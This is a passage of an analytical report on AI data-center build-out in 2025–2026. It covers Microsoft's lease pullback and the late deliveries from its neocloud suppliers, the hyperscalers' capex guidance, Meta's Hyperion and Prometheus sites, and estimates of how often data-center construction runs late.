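These events are consistent with Microsoft having reserved more space than it needed once it stopped planning for all of OpenAI's growth, but not with weak AI demand in general. TD Cowen, SemiAnalysis and Nadella all give OpenAI a central role, though they disagree about how far losing that work was Microsoft's choice. Late power probably explains why some signed leases were cancelled, but not most of the pullback, and the evidence for a shift between regions is weak.

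Microsoft may have been right to give up the leases, even though a shortage followed. Space due in 2027 could not have helped customers in 2025, and a site suited to training one company's models might not have helped them at all. Microsoft also had to decide before it knew how fast demand would grow.

Still, keeping the space as insurance would have been fairly cheap. An idle 100 MW building costs $5 million to $8 million a month, so 2 GW of empty buildings would cost $1.2 billion to $1.9 billion a year, or about 2% of Microsoft's $80 billion budget. But if the buildings stayed empty, most of the roughly $28 billion needed to build them would be wasted.

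Dylan Patel's firm had cut its forecast of Microsoft's 2028 capacity from 12–13 GW to about 9.5 GW. In the November interview, Patel asked Nadella why Microsoft hadn't built the difference and used it for its own products. Nadella replied that he would rather spread the construction over 2027 and 2028 and build some of it elsewhere. That is a reasonable defense of dropping leases, but a weaker one of freezing sites that already had power and were due to open just as Microsoft ran short of capacity.

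## What spending guidance and Meta's largest sites show about build speed

The hyperscalers' spending rose during 2026, whereas it might be expected to stall if a shortage of finished buildings were holding them back. The table shows each company's 2026 capex guidance in billions of dollars, from largest to smallest, as compiled by Fitzgerald (2026) in *Follow the CAPEX*.

| Company | January 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
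|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |

All of these figures are for calendar 2026. Microsoft's fiscal year ends in June, but Hood specified the calendar year on the company's July call, and Herrera reports the October figure on the same basis. Meta (2026) gave the July range in its own results. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Amazon repeated its figure in October.

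The companies have not given spending figures for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects capex to "increase significantly". Microsoft expects its spending to speed up in the first half of calendar 2027 as it pays for processors, more expensive memory and the outside capacity that arrived late, according to 钛媒体's *微软CFO：预计2027财年下半年资本支出将加速增长*, a Chinese news report of Hood's remarks. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies could spend a combined trillion dollars, at least 35% more than in 2026.

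### Why spending is a poor measure of speed

Higher prices could account for much of the increase. Amazon, Google and Meta together raised the midpoint of their guidance from $505 billion in January to $560 billion in October, or about 11%. The $25 billion that Microsoft blamed on component prices added about 15% to the cost of its whole plan. If the other three faced a similar increase, they could have raised their guidance by 11% without adding any servers. Their January guidance probably already included some of the price increase, so this is an upper limit on how much prices explain.

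Most of the money also goes to the equipment inside data centers. In the third quarter of 2026, Google spent about 65% of its technical infrastructure budget on servers and networking equipment, and 35% on data centers. Its total capex was $51.4 billion, so data centers received at most $18 billion. Epoch AI puts the cost of everything except IT hardware at $14 billion per gigawatt, so $18 billion would pay for about 1.3 GW. Because that money is spread over sites at every stage from bare land to final testing, a quarter's spending on buildings is a poor guide to how many opened in that quarter.

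S&P Global (2026) reported 60% for servers in July, but that figure counted networking equipment with the data centers, so the difference between it and the 65% does not show that Google was shifting money away from buildings.

The four companies also measure spending differently. Amazon's guidance covers its retail business as well as its cloud division, AWS. AWS accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion that Fitzgerald counted for the third quarter. Meta includes the principal it repays on finance leases. Microsoft's guidance fell from $190 billion in April to $175 billion in July because of its new lease accounting.

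That $15 billion change didn't affect construction, but it hints at how much space Microsoft was expecting. Microsoft recorded a total of $5.6 billion in finance leases in the June quarter. The leases it expected to drop out of capex over the next two quarters averaged about $7.5 billion a quarter, so it probably expected landlords to deliver more space than before.

Contracts for later years are larger still. At the end of September, Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun. These commitments are evidence that Google expects demand to last, but not that its suppliers will deliver on time.

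The final quarter of 2026 will be a better test. To meet their guidance, Google has to spend $63 billion to $73 billion, up from $51.4 billion in the third quarter, and Meta has to spend $49 billion to $59 billion, up from $34.9 billion. Increases that large depend on a lot of equipment and buildings being delivered before the end of December, so a shortfall would be a sign of late deliveries unless the companies also reported weaker demand.

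Cash may become another limit. Over the year to September, the four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell 70% to $62 billion. Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more than they took in during the third quarter. Jassy told analysts that Amazon "can fund this plan". Still, if one of the four slows down in 2027, it could be because of its finances rather than a lack of power or chips.

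### Microsoft's missing $5 billion

Microsoft is the clearest example of late capacity reducing capex. *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the company spent $45.2 billion in the quarter to September 2026, against its own forecast of more than $50 billion. Hood cut guidance for the calendar year by $5 billion because outside capacity was late.

The lease accounting can't explain the gap, because Hood had said in July that the forecast already allowed for it. Weak demand is also an unlikely cause, because Azure grew 48%, compared with a forecast of about 45% in constant currency, and Hood said demand still exceeded supply.

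The missing capacity was fairly small compared with the roughly 1 GW Microsoft had been adding each quarter. At Epoch AI's cost of $44 billion per gigawatt for a complete site, $5 billion would pay for about 110 MW, or about 170 MW if the money was only for servers. This helps explain how Azure could beat its forecast in the same quarter that outside providers fell short.

Microsoft did not name the providers. The research firm Aterio used satellite images to look for them, and its findings point to two of the neoclouds that Microsoft signed in late 2025. *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026), a Russian trade report from ServerNews, includes these findings, which Business Insider published first.

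IREN is building four data centers for Microsoft in Texas. On October 21, one of them, Horizon 4, still had no backup generators or cooling systems, and Aterio thought it might not be ready by the end of the year. IREN had already admitted that an equipment shortage delayed Horizon 1, which Microsoft accepted in August.

The other possible explanation for the $5 billion is a New Jersey site that the developer DataOne is building for Nebius. Aterio estimated that about 140 MW there could slip into 2027, which would be roughly enough to account for the full amount by itself. DataOne had trouble getting permits for the generators it first chose, then ran into more delays when it tried to switch to fuel cells. In September, regulators fined DataOne $1 million for running generators without the necessary permits.

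As Aterio describes them, neither delay involves a shortage of AI chips. Horizon 4 was waiting for electrical and cooling equipment, and the New Jersey site was waiting for permission to generate its own power. On-site generation is meant to avoid the wait for a grid connection, but DataOne seems to have ended up waiting for permission instead.

IREN blamed a customer's design revision as well as suppliers' schedules when it moved its target of more than $4 billion in annualized revenue from the end of 2026 to January 2027, or possibly the end of February. It did not name the customer, but CNBC reported that Microsoft's request for upgraded networking equipment had pushed the start of some service into January or February, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026). If both accounts are right, Microsoft caused part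 of the delay. Satellite images can show a missing generator but not a change in network design, so they may make construction look like a bigger share of the problem than it was.

### Microsoft reviews its suppliers

In early November, Bloomberg and CNBC reported that Microsoft was reviewing its relationships with neoclouds, citing people familiar with the discussions. A Microsoft spokesperson told CNBC that the company uses its own data centers, leased sites and outside partners, but did not confirm or deny the review.

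CNBC reported that Microsoft had not decided which providers to stop using. EconoTimes' *IREN and Microsoft Revise Texas Data Center Schedule; Delays Possible* (2026) adds that Microsoft was dropping some projects it considered risky at IREN, Nebius and Nscale, and weighing whether to sign new agreements. Both reports can be true, since Microsoft can drop a project and keep the provider.

Nscale had the most to lose. *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the UK project Microsoft left in October was one of Nscale's. Microsoft then declined an option to more than double its deal with Nscale for capacity in Texas, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft не воспользовалась опционом на расширение многомиллиардного договора аренды ИИ ЦОД Nscale* (2026). The option could have been worth tens of billions of dollars to Nscale, the same article reports.

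Shares in IREN fell 9%, Nebius 11% and CoreWeave 7% on November 5 after the news, according to *IREN Sinks 9% After Report Links It to Microsoft's AI Spending Delay* (Moadel, 2026). CoreWeave's fall suggests investors were worried about neoclouds in general, since Aterio's findings concerned only IREN and Nebius.

The review looks a little like the lease cancellations of 2025, when Microsoft could cite late power as a reason to leave contracts it may no longer have wanted. The delays are better documented this time, and a company short of capacity has good reason to avoid suppliers that miss their dates. But delays don't explain as easily why Microsoft turned down the Texas option, which was for future capacity. Microsoft might distrust Nscale, have found the price too high, or expect its own buildings to be enough by then.

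### Hyperion: a plan that grew fivefold

Meta's largest site accounts for very little of its capex. In December 2024, Meta announced a $10 billion data center in Richland Parish, Louisiana, with construction due to continue through 2030. Zuckerberg said in July 2025 that the site, by then called Hyperion, would be able to grow to 5 GW over several years. Meta was aiming for 2 GW by 2030.

In October 2025 Meta moved the project into a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl Capital, which took an 80% stake. Press reports put the deal at around $30 billion, but some of those figures were for the money raised. Meta put the development cost at $27 billion, which covered the buildings and their long-lived power, cooling and network infrastructure. By July 2026 the plan had reached $50 billion and 5 GW.

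The $50 billion almost certainly leaves out most of the servers. Epoch AI's figures give the following costs for 5 GW of server power:

5 × $14 billion = $70 billion for buildings, power and cooling

5 × $30 billion = $150 billion for IT hardware

If the 5 GW includes power for cooling, both totals would be somewhat lower, but $50 billion still would not pay for both the buildings and the servers, and it may not cover all the buildings.

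Fitzgerald reports that Meta has committed to pay 20% of an expected $41 billion for joint ventures in Louisiana and Texas, or about $8.2 billion. Outside investors provide the rest, and Fitzgerald was unsure whether even Meta's share counts as capex. The $50 billion plan for Louisiana exceeds the expected total for both ventures, so part of Hyperion's expansion must be outside them.

Meta is due to start leasing the Louisiana buildings in 2029, more than four years after it announced the site. That is over twice as long as Epoch AI found typical of the largest AI data centers. Hyperion is bigger than most, but its power supply probably contributes to the longer timeline too. The local utility, Entergy, is building three gas-fired plants with a combined capacity of about 2.3 GW, which Louisiana's regulators approved in August 2025. Entergy planned to open the first two in late 2028 and the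 third in 2029.

Those dates match the start of the lease, which suggests that power plants are limiting how fast Hyperion can be built. Nadella's remark about warm shells did not suggest a limit of this kind. The evidence is only circumstantial, because a campus this size would take years to build even with unlimited electricity. The three plants also cover less than half of the 5 GW, so the full plan needs more generation. One press report puts completion as late as 2036.

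Hyperion's main dates have not arrived, so it has not missed them. The rise from $10 billion to $50 billion is mostly because the plan grew, so it isn't evidence of a cost overrun or of progress in construction.

### Prometheus: tents and gas turbines

At Prometheus, its site in New Albany, Ohio, Meta instead put some of the servers in large weatherproof tents to save time. SemiAnalysis wrote in July 2025 that the tents used prefabricated power and cooling modules, so crews had less to build on site. Zuckerberg said that month that Prometheus would come online in 2026 and would be Meta's first cluster of more than 1 GW.

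Meta also arranged for power that did not depend entirely on the grid. The pipeline company Williams agreed to build two gas-fired plants for Meta near Prometheus, with a combined capacity of 400 MW, and planned to finish them in the second half of 2026. The plants would supply less than half of what the 1 GW site needs, so Prometheus still requires other power.

The tents are good evidence that Meta saw construction time, rather than chip supply, as its limit in 2025. A company waiting for chips would have had time to put up ordinary buildings. Meta accepted less durable ones because it expected servers to arrive before permanent buildings were ready, or at least wanted to make sure that buildings would not delay it.

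In late 2025, Epoch AI used satellite imagery to project that Prometheus would reach 1 GW during 2026. Meta's promise to have the site "online" is looser, since switching on the first few halls would meet it. Meta's quarterly results report spending for the whole company, not power use at each site, so they can't show whether Prometheus has reached 1 GW. Even if the gas plants were finished on schedule, Meta would have little room for delay in getting the site to full power before the end of the year.

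### How common are delays?

Published estimates suggest that data center delays are normal. ServerNews and Currence both estimate that 30% to 50% of the capacity due in 2026 will be late, though the ServerNews figure may not be independent. The investment bank Jefferies calculated that by the middle of 2026, construction had begun on only half of the sites due to open by the end of the year. Hardly any of the other half could open in time, which supports the upper end of the range.

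The largest AI sites appear to be doing better. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026), which uses Epoch AI's data, listed 76 of them as operating and 20 as under construction in November 2026. But a site can be operating while most of it is unfinished, and a list of the largest sites probably leaves out projects that never started. Hyperscalers can also pay suppliers for priority, as they did with transformers, but smaller developers often can't afford to.

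Such estimates also treat a short delay like a long one. If IREN hands over a building in January instead of December, the capacity counts as missing from 2026, although Microsoft has lost only a few weeks. A site with no grid connection counts the same way, even though its owner could wait years for one.
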